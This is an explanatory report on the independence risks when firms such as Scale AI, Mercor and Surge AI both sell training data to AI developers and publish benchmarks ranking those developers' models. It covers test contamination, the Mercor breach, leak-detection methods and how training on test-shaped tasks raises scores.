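# Independence risks when one firm both supplies training data and grades frontier models

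## Companies that sell training data and also grade models

Developers of large language models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, buy some of their training data from data vendors. The vendors recruit lawyers, doctors, programmers and other specialists and turn their work into examples, preference judgements, practice tasks and simulated workplaces for AI models. Some vendors also publish benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring method, and rank their customers' models on them. A data vendor that also publishes or sells grades of AI models is a dual-role firm. Scale AI, Mercor and Surge AI are prominent examples.

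People read a benchmark score as a fact about the model. If the firm that set the test also sold the developer training data, part of the score may come from that sale. Nobody has publicly shown a data vendor falsifying a ranking, but ordinary business could tilt scores without any intent to deceive.

### What the vendors sell

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. Post-training then shapes how it answers questions and carries out work. Three post-training methods account for most of the trade in data. Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, described their history in a mid-2026 Sequoia Capital talk, *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*.

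The simplest method is imitation, or supervised fine-tuning. An expert writes a prompt and a good answer, and the developer trains the model to produce similar answers. The data company sells the developer these finished demonstrations. Surge AI's *Products*, an undated catalogue, lists demonstrations that teach a model to use a computer and navigate the web.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model writes two or more answers to the same prompt and a person picks the best one. The developer typically uses many such choices to build an automatic scorer, then trains the language model to produce answers that the scorer rates highly. The vendor supplies the human choices. Anthropic was already buying this kind of feedback in March 2023, when Surge AI published a case study about the work.

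Since OpenAI's o1 model, developers have put growing effort into a third method, reinforcement learning on tasks with a built-in score. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at start-ups and AI labs in early 2026 for a newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI. In the cycle they describe, the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the developer uses the scored attempts to update the model's weights (its internal parameters) so that successful strategies become more likely. Some common algorithms compare several attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing from a task it always fails or always solves. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 tries.

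For this method, the vendor delivers tasks, each with a prompt and a grader, and often an environment in which the model does them. In Foody's legal example, lawyers from large firms write a scenario based on a real project and outline the emails, messages and files that would have gone with it. Mercor loads these into working copies of office software. The model then has to work out, say, an oil tanker company's maximum liability, and its answer is graded using a grading sheet the lawyers wrote.

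Barber and Denain's interviewees said that a task usually sells for $200 to $2,000, and that exclusive rights cost roughly four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. Foody gave a wider range, $50 to $10,000, and said that some leading developers might buy 50,000 tasks a month.

### How a benchmark turns answers into a score

A program can check some test answers by comparing a number with the right one or running code against a set of tests. A legal memo or a slide deck has no single correct version, so an expert writes a rubric, a list of criteria for marking the answer. In one of Surge's examples, a biography of Shakespeare earns five points for tracing his path from Stratford to the Globe. Paying experts to mark every answer from every model would be slow and expensive, so many benchmarks use a judge model, a second language model that checks the answer against each criterion.

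Mercor's APEX-1 tests models on work in banking, consulting, law and medicine. According to Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology* as of November 2026, each model attempts 400 tasks four times, a judge model grades the answers using the experts' rubrics, and Mercor reports the mean score.

When two models score close together, whoever chooses the scoring rule, including whether to average, can determine which one ranks first. On GDP.pdf, a Surge AI benchmark about reading professional documents, a model passes a task only by meeting every criterion. In Surge's early results, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 25% of tasks and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 passed 23%. By the average share of criteria met, Claude led GPT-5.5 by 76.94% to 76.76%. Gaps this small may be noise.

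The judge model adds its own uncertainty. For sudo L7, a software engineering benchmark from October 2026, Surge compared three candidate judge models with human engineers. Surge AI's *Research* reports that each model agreed with an engineer on 85–86% of verdicts, about as often as two engineers agreed with each other. Roughly one verdict in seven therefore remained open to dispute.

These scores reach people with money and authority. Mercor invites buyers to base purchasing decisions on APEX in *Leverage human intelligence at the scale of AI*, an undated page for business customers. Investors see the rankings too. Foody showed one in his talk at an event held by the venture capital firm Sequoia. Developers cite vendors' benchmarks when they release a model. Surge AI announced in June 2026 that Anthropic had included two of its benchmarks in the system card (the technical document that accompanies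 a release) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI used GDP.pdf in its GPT-5.6 release a month later. Epoch AI, an independent institute, takes its GDP.pdf figures straight from Surge's public leaderboard, so its charts can include a vendor's own numbers. Scale AI was advertising "AISI-approved" evaluations in February 2025, a reference to a government AI safety institute.

### Why one firm comes to do both jobs

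Training and testing a model can both use the same kind of object, a task with a scorer. Barber and Denain found that a developer can use one environment and its tasks for reinforcement learning, for benchmarking, or for generating demonstrations to imitate. Foody likewise said that the scorer can serve "either for evals or for training". This dual use has been documented at least once. In December 2025, Surge reported that the expert-written rubrics from AdvancedIF, an instruction-following test it had built with Meta, also worked as reward signals in training.

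Training and test tasks also require the same people. Writing a hard, fair legal task takes a lawyer who knows where models go wrong, whether the task is for training or testing. One researcher told Barber and Denain that the best writers of training tasks are probably "the people who create benchmarks that actually get used". The vendors advertise this overlap. Surge AI's *Frontier Data, Off the Shelf* (undated) offers training data, tests and environments by "the same experts" who work on its projects for leading labs, and Mercor says on its benchmark site that its ready-made training sets come from the same network of experts as its tests.

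A benchmark that exposes a model's weakness can also help the firm sell data that might fix it. Asked how Mercor prices its data, Foody said that customers want to be "at the frontier on a given leaderboard", and that the company works backwards from that goal to a number of tasks and a price. He did not say whose leaderboards he meant. Training is a much larger business than benchmarking. An employee of one start-up that builds environments estimated that requests for training use outnumber requests for benchmarks by 10 or 20 to one.

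A vendor can sell the same training task to several developers, but a test task has to stay secret because it loses its value once a model has practised on it. Careful benchmark makers therefore keep a held-out test set, which is a set of tasks excluded from training so that the score reflects problems the model has not seen. In a dual-role firm, the company responsible for keeping test tasks separate from training tasks also makes its living by selling the training tasks.

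### Scale AI, Mercor and Surge AI

Scale AI opened its Safety, Evaluations and Alignment Lab, SEAL, in November 2023 and began publishing rankings on 29 May 2024. *Scale's SEAL Research Lab Launches Expert-Evaluated LLM Leaderboards* (2024), which announced the rankings, described the company as a "third-party model evaluator" and promised private test sets. It also quoted a former chief AI officer of the US Defense Department, who said that government agencies and the public needed an independent third party like Scale. Developers can log the questions a tester sends to their models over the internet, so by default Scale would list a model only if none of its developer's models had faced those questions before. Scale was selling to developers at the time. Its funding announcement from the same year lists Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the organisations that trusted it.

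Both sides of the business have grown since. In a review of the previous year, Scale AI (2026) described a data business that helps leading labs "train, test, and improve" their models, and credited SEAL with 15 new benchmarks and more than 450 published evaluations in 2025. Scale AI said in an undated product announcement that nearly half of its new data projects included reinforcement learning environments for training and evaluation. On 9 March 2026, SEAL became part of a wider research group, Scale Labs. *Introducing Scale Labs* (Liu, 2026) describes the group's remit as including post-training methods as well as evaluation. Staff roles also span both areas. At a research conference in July 2026, Scale AI's speakers included a "Head of Post-Training & Eval Research", and its director of agent capabilities and environments was one of the presenters of SWE-Bench Pro, the company's best-known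 coding benchmark.

By 22 October 2026 Scale Labs' *Leaderboards* covered more than 20 benchmarks and over 100 models. Besides SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmarks include Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert academic questions made with the Center for AI Safety, and MCP Atlas, which tests the use of software tools. The rule on first exposure was still in place. Scale now says less about which developers it serves. Its description of itself on the site of the French trade body Numeum, which dates from after March 2026, names only one leading AI developer, Meta. *Inside Scale AI's New Robot Labs* (Drew, The Information) reports that Meta has also bought nearly half of Scale. Scale has not announced any plan to stop selling data, and its incoming chief executive, Francis deSouza, expected the need for data labelling to keep growing, according to Axios' *Scale AI taps former Google Cloud executive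 as new CEO* (2026).

Mercor started publishing benchmarks later and presented them in more openly commercial terms. *The AI Productivity Index (APEX)* (Vidgen, Fennelly and colleagues, 2025) introduced its first test, with 200 cases, in September 2025. Most of the named authors, including Foody, worked at Mercor, and the others included academics such as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. *Expanding the AI Productivity Index (APEX)* (Foody, Nitski and Vidgen, 2025) doubled the held-out set to 400 cases on 10 December. Versions for software engineering and for long, multi-step office work followed in January 2026, and one for accounting in March. Mercor also runs other organisations' tests, including some from OpenAI, Meta and its competitor Scale, and adds its own tasks to several of them.

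In late November 2026, Mercor advertised more than 50,000 expert-written tasks for sale, "ready to train on today", between two groups of model rankings on its *APEX Benchmarks* page. Mercor says on the same page that it keeps the full APEX task set private so that nobody can train on it. One of the listed tests, on physical engineering, is a joint project with Google, whose models it ranks. Google's best model ranked fourth on that test, behind two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. The partnership had not put Google first, but a single table cannot show whether it gave Google a smaller advantage.

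Mercor lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Cohere under the heading "Trusted by teams at" but doesn't say what they bought or when. In November 2026, Mercor's *Frontier data for frontier AI* also claimed "the top 5 AI labs" as users, without naming them. Financial documents seen by journalists provide better evidence. Weinberg and Hornstein report in *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* that gross revenue for the first half of 2026 was $614 million, about 91% of it from makers of foundation models (the large general-purpose models at issue here). Mercor has told potential investors that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among its top customers. All three companies have models in Mercor's rankings.

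Surge AI sells everything from demonstrations and preference data to rubrics, environments and evaluation by human experts. It also publishes benchmarks frequently. Its *Blog* entries for 2026 include Hemingway-bench for writing (February), Riemann-bench for research mathematics (March), GDP.pdf (April) and DAYJOB, a family of long professional assignments (September), to which it added accounting in early December. In August it combined eight of its tests into a single figure, the Tuesday Work Index. In describing the index, Surge AI explained that it finds ideas for new tests by running models on its own data and in its own environments and watching where they fail, so its tests are based partly on its training products.

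Surge AI has been unusually open about its clients. Its undated job advertisement, *Strategic Product Manager*, names OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google as partners. Its blog describes a set of 8,500 school mathematics problems for OpenAI, in a June 2022 post, as well as human evaluations of a Microsoft model in June 2026 and a human baseline for an Anthropic research project in September 2026. Surge also offers other businesses both evaluation and training, under the headings "Evaluate", "Improve" and "Train" in its undated *Frontier Data for Enterprise*.

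Surge and Mercor have each trained openly available models on their own tasks and published the gains, which are direct evidence of how much a vendor's data can raise a model's score.

### What sets the dual role apart

Another common conflict of interest in AI evaluation arises when a developer grades its own models. OpenAI, for example, wrote GDPval, a test of economically valuable work, and HealthBench Professional, a test of clinical conversations, and ranks its own models on both. The bias can also work against the developer. In its notes on HealthBench Professional, Mercor points out that OpenAI chose examples that were hard for OpenAI's models, which makes it harder to compare them fairly with other companies' models. In either case, readers can see who wrote the test and take that into account.

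A developer may also pay an outside evaluator that sells it only evaluations. Epoch AI comes close to this case. Its list of funders shows money from OpenAI for developing the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath in 2024 and 2025, from Anthropic for a small pilot in 2024, and from xAI for model evaluations in 2025. An evaluator in that position might grade a client leniently to keep the fee.

A dual-role firm has more reason than a paid evaluator to avoid offending a customer, who may also be buying tens of thousands of training tasks from it. Unlike the evaluator, it also influences the model it grades, because the developer trains on its tasks, its rubrics and its experts' sense of a good answer. This can shift a score even if every grader is scrupulous and no customer complains.

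That could happen in four ways. The first is contamination, where a model's training data contains test tasks, answers or close copies of them. The second is teaching to the test, which means training on tasks that share a test's form, tools and grading style but none of its items. Third, the same people or judge models can set the standard in both training and testing, so that a model learns the graders' preferences along with the skills being tested. Fourth, customers or owners can pressure a firm over what it measures or publishes.

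## How test questions can end up in training data

Test tasks can end up in training data without anyone cheating. Many people and computers handle a test task between the day an expert drafts it and the day the firm retires it. If the firm also sells training data, some of those people and computers also handle the tasks it sells.

### The life of a test task

A test question can leak into training data through the person who wrote it. For example, a shipping lawyer may invent a liability dispute for a benchmark in March, then write training tasks for the same firm in May and include a dispute that depends on the same contract clause. A confidentiality agreement does little to prevent this, because the lawyer doesn't share any document and may not notice the resemblance. Mercor uses one network of experts for both jobs, which makes this kind of reuse possible but doesn't show that it has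 happened.

The firm then stores the finished task, perhaps in the same library as its training tasks, with only a label or an access rule separating them. If a test task is mislabeled, the firm could send it to a customer. An employee could also use a good test scenario as the template for a new order. Nobody appears to have documented a mistake like this at Scale, Mercor or Surge.

Outsiders can find it hard to tell which test tasks are secret. Richards, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) introduced APEX-Agents, Mercor's test of long office assignments, and published all 480 tasks with their rubrics and reference answers. On its later rankings page, *The AI Productivity Index for Agents*, Mercor describes the entire dataset as open but also says that the full task set stays private so that nobody can train on it. If the ranking uses the 480 published tasks, any developer may have trained on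 them, and a high score no longer shows how well a model handles unfamiliar work. Mercor was clearer about APEX-1. In December 2025, it released 100 cases for anyone to train on, separate from the 400 it holds out for the ranking (Mercor, 2025).

Running the test exposes the questions again, because the tester usually has to send each one to the model's developer. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues contrast this with the SAT, an American college entrance exam. A student forgets most of the questions, whereas a developer can log them all and train a later model on them. The log would not include the answer key, but the developer could hire experts to supply the answers.

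The firm eventually retires its test questions. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng et al., 2025) proposes that benchmark owners replace a fixed share of the questions in every round and publish the old ones so that researchers can audit them. A data vendor could also sell the old questions, since a hard task with a tested rubric is still good training material. Unlike publication, which gives every developer the same questions, a sale would give them only to customers, who would gain an advantage if the new questions resembled the old ones.

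### The Mercor breach

Thieves can take tasks at any of these stages. In March 2026 a hacking group called TeamPCP planted code in LiteLLM, a free tool that programmers use to connect their software to AI services. The code stole login credentials. Mercor confirmed that it was one of thousands of companies affected (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). An extortion gang, Lapsus$, then claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records. Nolan also mentioned unconfirmed reports that the thieves had obtained datasets used by Mercor's customers.

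Kannegieter wrote in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* that the stolen data were allegedly on sale for $1 million, but cautioned that outsiders did not know how much of the material was annotated training data and how much was information about the experts. Meta paused its contracts with Mercor within days. It later ended the work after a security review, according to teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*.

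On 25 June, Mercor (2026) announced that it had completed its investigation and that the impact on customer information was "very limited", because many customers work on their own platforms rather than Mercor's. The statement does not mention Mercor's own benchmarks, and Nolan's report does not mention test material, so neither establishes what happened to the benchmarks.

The one public claim that benchmark records leaked is weak. An anonymous analyst examined two small files released by Lapsus$ and, in *Anatomy of Mercor's Data Breach*, listed workspaces whose names seem to refer to Humanity's Last Exam and AIME, an American school mathematics competition. Neither is Mercor's own test, and a workspace named after a test may hold only practice problems modelled on it. There is therefore no reliable evidence that the breach exposed secret test tasks, though Mercor has not publicly ruled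 it out.

### How to look for a leak

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model has trained on GSM8k, a set of school maths problems that Surge AI made for OpenAI and OpenAI released in 2021. In one problem, James writes a three-page letter to each of two friends twice a week, and the model has to work out that he writes 624 pages a year.

The simplest way to find test problems in training data is to search for long runs of words from each problem. Developers often do this before training and delete whatever matches. The search misses translations and versions with changed details. Software that compares meanings can catch some of these, but it may also remove legitimate problems that are merely similar. Both searches require access to the training data, which the developers of leading models rarely share. Wohnig and colleagues note that audits based on matching text require at least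 partial knowledge of that data.

Benchmark makers can also add a marker string, a long random sequence of characters, to every file of a test. A developer can then filter out any document that contains the string, and an outsider can check whether a model can complete it. A model that completes the string has probably seen one of the files, or at least a web page that quotes the string. A model's failure to complete it is very weak evidence that it hasn't seen the questions, because someone who pastes a question into a spreadsheet will probably leave the marker behind, and a writer who reuses the idea from memory certainly will.

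Other methods need access only to the model. Wohnig and colleagues cite an experiment with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, in which GPT-4 correctly filled in hidden answers 57% of the time, well above chance. A model might guess some of these from general knowledge, so the result at most suggests that the test was in GPT-4's training data.

A researcher can also rewrite the question, for example by giving James five pages and three friends. A model that has memorised "624" will get the new version wrong. But if the model learned from the leaked problem how to solve problems of this kind, it will get the new version right, and the leak will go unnoticed. Changing the numbers also produces only questions similar to the old ones, so it tests a small part of school mathematics.

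### GSM1k, a fresh twin of an old test

A more thorough check is to write a whole new test that matches the old one in everything but its questions. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this at Scale AI in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, which introduced GSM1k as a match for GSM8k. Scale's writers looked at three GSM8k problems at a time and wrote new ones that needed the same number of steps, without help from a language model. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and Scale discarded it if the two answers differed. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,419 remained after this stage and 1,375 passed a further quality audit. The team then removed problems until the answer sizes matched those in GSM8k, which left 1,205.

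The comparison works only if GSM1k and GSM8k are equally hard, so the team checked that too. Nineteen people tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem from a group of five and succeeded 21.83% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Fourteen others solved an average of 4.36 GSM1k problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.07 from GSM8k, so the new test was, if anything, slightly easier. Two older language models, trained only on data from before 2021, did about equally well on both.

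A model that was simply good at school arithmetic should therefore have scored about as well on GSM1k. Many did, including the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. But the worst performers scored about eight percentage points lower, and almost every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new test. Microsoft makes Phi, and Scale listed Microsoft that year among the organisations that trusted Scale. In at least this case, a dual-role firm published an unflattering result despite a commercial tie.

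Zhang and colleagues then asked whether leaked questions had caused the drops. A language model assigns a probability to each next piece of text, and text from its training data tends to get higher probabilities. For each GSM8k problem, they calculated the average

(1/c) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

where c is the number of characters in the problem and p is the probability of each piece of text, given everything before it. Models that found the GSM8k problems more predictable tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36, where 1 would be a perfect match.

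Math-Shepherd, a version of Mistral with extra mathematical training, had one of the largest drops even though it assigned relatively low probability to the GSM8k text. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the automatic scorer used in its training had passed on information about the right reasoning. The Llemma models' public training data include a few GSM8k problems, yet the models showed almost no drop, so a few leaked questions do not always raise a score. A score can also rise without any leak, for instance if a developer trains on new problems of the same form.

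A twin test can miss a leak if the model is strong. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score did not drop on the twin test. The company is unlikely to have protected only its largest model from contamination, so Zhang and colleagues think the model was probably good enough to solve new problems even if it had seen the old ones. Equal scores on both tests are good evidence that the old score was not inflated, but they cannot show that the old questions stayed out of training.

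A new test written to match an older one also becomes less useful over time. To test commercial models, Scale had to send GSM1k to their developers. The team believed that developers typically do not train on such material, but it withheld a few problems in case they did. It also promised to publish the whole set by June 2025, or sooner if three open models with different origins reached 95%. Meanwhile, Scale made GSM1k the basis of its first mathematics ranking. In an early version of that ranking, on what is now the Scale Labs site, the leader scored 96.6% and the top five models were within two points of one another, so the test was by then too easy to separate the best models, whether or not its problems had leaked.

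### What secrecy protects and what it costs

Scale kept GSM1k private because developers collect much of their training text from the web, and published questions can easily end up in it. Truong and colleagues add an argument from economics, treating a benchmark as a game in which the owner sets the test and the developer then decides where to direct its effort. A developer that knows the exact questions can easily get a high score by training on them, while one that is unsure what will come up has more reason to improve the model generally.

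When a test is private, outsiders have to trust the owner because they can't check whether a question is ambiguous, whether the answer key is right, or whether the selection of questions happens to suit one company's models. Wohnig and colleagues object that the owner alone controls access, updates and scoring. Truong and colleagues would keep the questions secret but publish what the test is meant to measure, how it does so, and the evidence that it works. The SAT comes close to this. Truong and colleagues rate Scale's SEAL high for the privacy of its content and only low to moderate for the openness of its design.

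Keeping questions off the web solves only part of the problem for a dual-role firm, because some of its writers work on both training data and test questions, and its sales department has customers who want higher scores. Wohnig and colleagues suggest that test owners publish a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of each question and answer in advance and later reveal a random selection, so that anyone can confirm the owner has not altered the revealed questions. A hash cannot show whether someone sold a question in the meantime, which is one reason to consider giving a third party custody of the test.

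### Scale's first-exposure and 60-day rules

Scale AI has published two rules meant to protect its rankings from contamination. One, the first-exposure rule, has been in force since the SEAL rankings began and excludes a model if its developer has already had a chance to log the questions. Scale allowed an exception for major launches where it believed the risk was low, in which case the new model would appear greyed out with a warning. The Scale Labs site has also carried a shorter version of the rule without the exception.

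The rule covers what a developer can learn from being tested, but not what it may have bought from Scale beforehand. A developer could train a model for months on similar questions by the same writers, then see the official questions for the first time and still qualify. The rule is also hard to keep, because each new generation of models needs either new questions or an exception.

Outsiders can see the greyed-out entries but cannot tell whether any are missing. Scale knows which models it has tested, and each developer knows what it has logged. In 2024 Scale said it planned to have outside organisations review its work. Truong and colleagues, writing later, still describe that review as planned.

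Scale launched SEAL Showdown, a ranking of leading models, in September 2025. Contributors to Outlier, Scale's platform for freelance workers, can chat with the models in a free app, which sometimes asks them to choose between two responses. Their votes produce the ranking, but they would also make useful preference data for training. In *Introducing SEAL Showdown*, Gu (2025) promised that Scale would not pass on any data less than 60 days old that came from "the same distribution" as the votes.

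This stops a developer from buying the latest votes and tuning a model to please the people who cast them. But it seems to leave Scale free to sell votes that are 61 days old, and tastes probably don't change much in two months. If contributors preferred long answers with headings in June, a model trained on June's votes would probably still appeal to them in September. Gu also did not explain whether "the same distribution" includes judgements that the same contributors make in paid projects for developers. Checking compliance would require Scale's contracts and delivery records, which are not public. There is no evidence that Scale has broken the promise or sold older Showdown votes.

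### FrontierMath and OpenAI

Epoch AI's arrangement with OpenAI over FrontierMath led to the best-documented dispute so far about a customer's access to a test, although Epoch AI is not a data vendor.

OpenAI paid for the 300 advanced mathematics problems at the core of FrontierMath and owns them, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI could see the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to a planned set of 50, which Epoch would withhold. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

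Epoch announced FrontierMath in November 2024 without naming OpenAI, because the contract required OpenAI's permission and Epoch did not yet have it. In December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% on the benchmark, compared with about 2% for earlier models. OpenAI had given permission shortly before that announcement, and Epoch then disclosed the partnership. Epoch did not explain until January 2025 that OpenAI owned the problems and had access to most of the solutions.

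Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known either. They had signed agreements to keep their problems secret, and most assumed that only Epoch would use them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch later acknowledged that its contract did not prohibit it from telling them that an AI company was paying.

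Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch responded to the criticism in an online discussion titled *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Besiroglu wrote that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems, and that a separate set of problems, unseen by OpenAI, would let Epoch verify results independently. In its formal clarification, however, Epoch said that it was still finalising that set and that OpenAI would receive the problems without the solutions. A company with strong mathematicians could presumably solve some of them itself.

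OpenAI had most of the FrontierMath solutions when it announced o3's score on the benchmark, and outsiders had no way to check that it had kept them out of training. No public evidence shows that OpenAI trained o3 on FrontierMath.

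## How training tasks shaped like the test raise scores

Training a model on tasks similar to those in a test can raise its score even if no test questions have leaked, because the model learns which tools the test provides, how the files are organised, what form an answer should take and what the grader rewards.

Searches for leaked questions do not detect training on tasks shaped like the test. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a fairly thorough search that compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items but left out the tests' answers and scoring criteria. A training task with a new story but the same scoring criteria as a test item would therefore have passed.

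Researchers disagree about whether training on tasks shaped like the test is wrong. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) calls it "biased overtraining" and treats it, like contamination, as a way to cheat. Other researchers see it as ordinary preparation that makes scores hard to compare.

### What a model can learn about APEX-Agents

A model can learn a lot about the format of APEX-Agents, Mercor's test of long office assignments. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes the original 480 tasks, divided equally between investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. The tasks are set in 33 simulated projects, called "worlds". To create each world, professionals spent five to ten days acting out a project as partners, analysts and clients. The files they produced, 166 per world on average, make up the world. The model has nine applications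 and 63 tools, but no web search. A run of more than 250 steps counts as a failure.

One of the shorter tasks is to calculate a company's price-to-earnings ratio to two decimal places. The model has to take the share price from a valuation spreadsheet and divide it by the earnings per share from a particular set of annual accounts. The finance is simple, so most of the difficulty is in finding the right two files and reporting the number as requested.

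The experts wrote about four pass-or-fail criteria per task. A judge model checks the final answer and any changed files against each one, but does not see how the model got there. The main measure is Pass@1, the chance that a model meets every criterion when it tries a randomly chosen task once. Mercor originally ran each task eight times, so

Pass@1 = (1/480) × Σ (sᵢ / 8)

where sᵢ is the number of successful runs on task i. A model that succeeds in two runs out of eight earns 0.25 for that task. A second measure, the mean score, gives partial credit by averaging the share of criteria met.

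A model can know the relevant law or finance and still score badly. In the first results, Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model from Moonshot AI, exceeded the step limit in 29.8% of its attempts, often because it got stuck in a loop. Practice in the same environment could probably prevent many of those failures without teaching the model any law.

### How practice with a format changed the rankings

The clearest measurement of this effect comes from older and simpler tests. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) tested 56 base models, which had not yet had post-training, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and GSM8K, a school mathematics test. They compared models trained before November 2023 with those trained after it, because developers began describing around then how they mixed instructions and question-and-answer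 material into the first stage of training.

Newer models might score higher simply because their developers used more computing power. To allow for this, the researchers fitted the equation

A = α × max(0, log C − cₑ) + θN + r + ε

Here A is a model's accuracy and C is the computing power used to train it. The score from guessing is r, the constant cₑ marks the point at which scores start to rise above r, α sets how fast they rise, and ε is random noise. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ measures the newer models' advantage at equal computing power. This advantage was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

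The newer models could have scored higher because they were better or because they had more practice, and few developers had published their training data. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore gave all 56 models the same practice before testing them again. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Older models improved far more than newer ones, and the remaining difference between them was small and not statistically significant.

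The older and newer models may have differed in other ways too, so the team also created the effect deliberately. They trained copies of the older models on the practice questions and compared them with the originals. The copies gained a lead much like that of the newer models, and the lead disappeared once the team trained the originals on those questions too.

Another experiment changed only the format of the questions. Two other tests, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, normally score a model by which of four answers it assigns the highest probability after the question, without showing it the list of options. Newer models had no significant advantage in this format, but they had a large one when the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple choice, with all four options listed. When the researchers removed the options from MMLU, the newer models' lead disappeared. The newer models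 had mostly become better at multiple choice, and did not necessarily know more. Leaked questions are an unlikely explanation, because only the presentation of the questions changed.

Equal practice also changed the models' rankings. On GSM8K, the models moved an average of 7.7 places, and one moved 21. On MMLU, they moved an average of 4.8 places, and the largest move was 16.

These models are small and old by late 2026 standards, and a multiple-choice question has much less format to learn than a simulated law firm, so the size of the effect may differ on tests like APEX-Agents. But the study shows that practice with a test's format alone can create an apparent lead of many points.

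Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues do not consider this kind of training misconduct. They compare it to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers did not forbid altitude training, and other athletes took it up. The researchers likewise propose giving all models the same practice before comparing them.

### Mercor's training experiments

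Mercor has published experiments in which it or a partner trained an open model on Mercor's tasks and compared the model's APEX-Agents scores before and after. These are useful evidence because each comparison starts from the same model, so most of the change in score should come from the training.

In January 2026, Mercor worked with Applied Compute, a company that trains AI agents for businesses. Foody, Vidgen and Robinson (2026) report in *Expert data drives model performance* that Applied Compute trained GLM 4.6, an open Chinese model, on 874 tasks from 50 worlds. None of the tasks or worlds appeared in the benchmark. GLM 4.6 started with a Pass@1 of 3.8% and a mean score of 12.1%, and one pass through the training tasks nearly doubled both. In corporate law, Pass@1 tripled. However, the starting Pass@1 was equivalent to only about 18 of the benchmark's 480 tasks, so nearly doubling it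 added fewer than 18 more.

One example suggests that the model had learned something useful. Both the original and trained models were asked whether a company's payments to shareholders complied with US tax law. The original model accepted the documents without question and wrote a polished memo saying that the payments broadly complied. The trained model read the relevant sections of the tax code, checked the payments with a short program and found that one shareholder had been overpaid.

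In February, Applied Compute trained GLM-4.7 on almost 2,000 tasks. *Scaling Data leads to SOTA Legal Performance on APEX-Agents* (Foody, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the resulting model, Applied Compute: Small, placed fourth on APEX-Agents by mean score, while GLM-4.7 placed 17th. It came first in corporate law, with a Pass@1 of 26.6%. Compared with GLM-4.7, it finished tasks in an average of 43 steps instead of 72, wrote final answers about three times as long, and ran code in 98% of its attempts instead of 19%.

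Mercor announced another result in a social media post in June. It said it had worked with Trajectory Labs to raise the pass rate of GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, from 5% to 25% on APEX-Agents. The post, reproduced in Backlist (2026), a daily selection of social media posts, gives few details.

The September experiment is the best documented, because Mercor published the training program, the trained models and records of their runs. *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026) describes how Mercor trained Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model from Alibaba, on 1,928 tasks from its own off-the-shelf catalogue. Pass@1 rose from 16.11% to 27.29%. A much smaller Qwen model improved by a similar amount and overtook Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Mercor says the training tasks have "the same shape as the public benchmark" but use none of the benchmark's worlds or prompts.

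Other companies have reported similar gains. Surge AI trained GLM 4.6 in a simulated customer support department with 23 tools, and Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *EnterpriseGym Corecraft*, conclude that the model's new abilities extended beyond the tasks it had practised. Applied Compute trained GLM-5.1 for Harvey, a legal AI company that publishes its own benchmark. On test tasks kept out of training but chosen to mirror the full benchmark, the model went from meeting 85.3% of the criteria to 91.3%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Training on tasks that resemble a test can therefore raise an open model's score on that test above those of the leading commercial models.

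### How much of the gain was real skill

Mercor has a reasonable defence against the charge that it merely taught its models to pass its own test. The training set contained no test tasks, and in April, Robinson (2026), in *Generalization results from training on the APEX-Agents dev set*, tested the February model on other benchmarks to check whether its abilities had really improved.

On OpenAI's GDPval, the model's win-or-tie rate rose from 55.0% to 62.7%. On Toolathalon, which has long tasks across 32 applications and 604 tools, its score rose from 26.5% to 34.6%. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA, two tests of academic knowledge, barely changed. The training tasks did not teach academic science, so the flat scores mainly show that the model had not lost other abilities.

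Toolathalon is the strongest part of this evidence because Mercor did not write it and Robinson averaged three runs. The GDPval result comes from a single run. The public version of GDPval has 220 tasks, so the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 4.7 points if we treat them as independent. The 7.7-point gain is probably real but could be partly or wholly noise.

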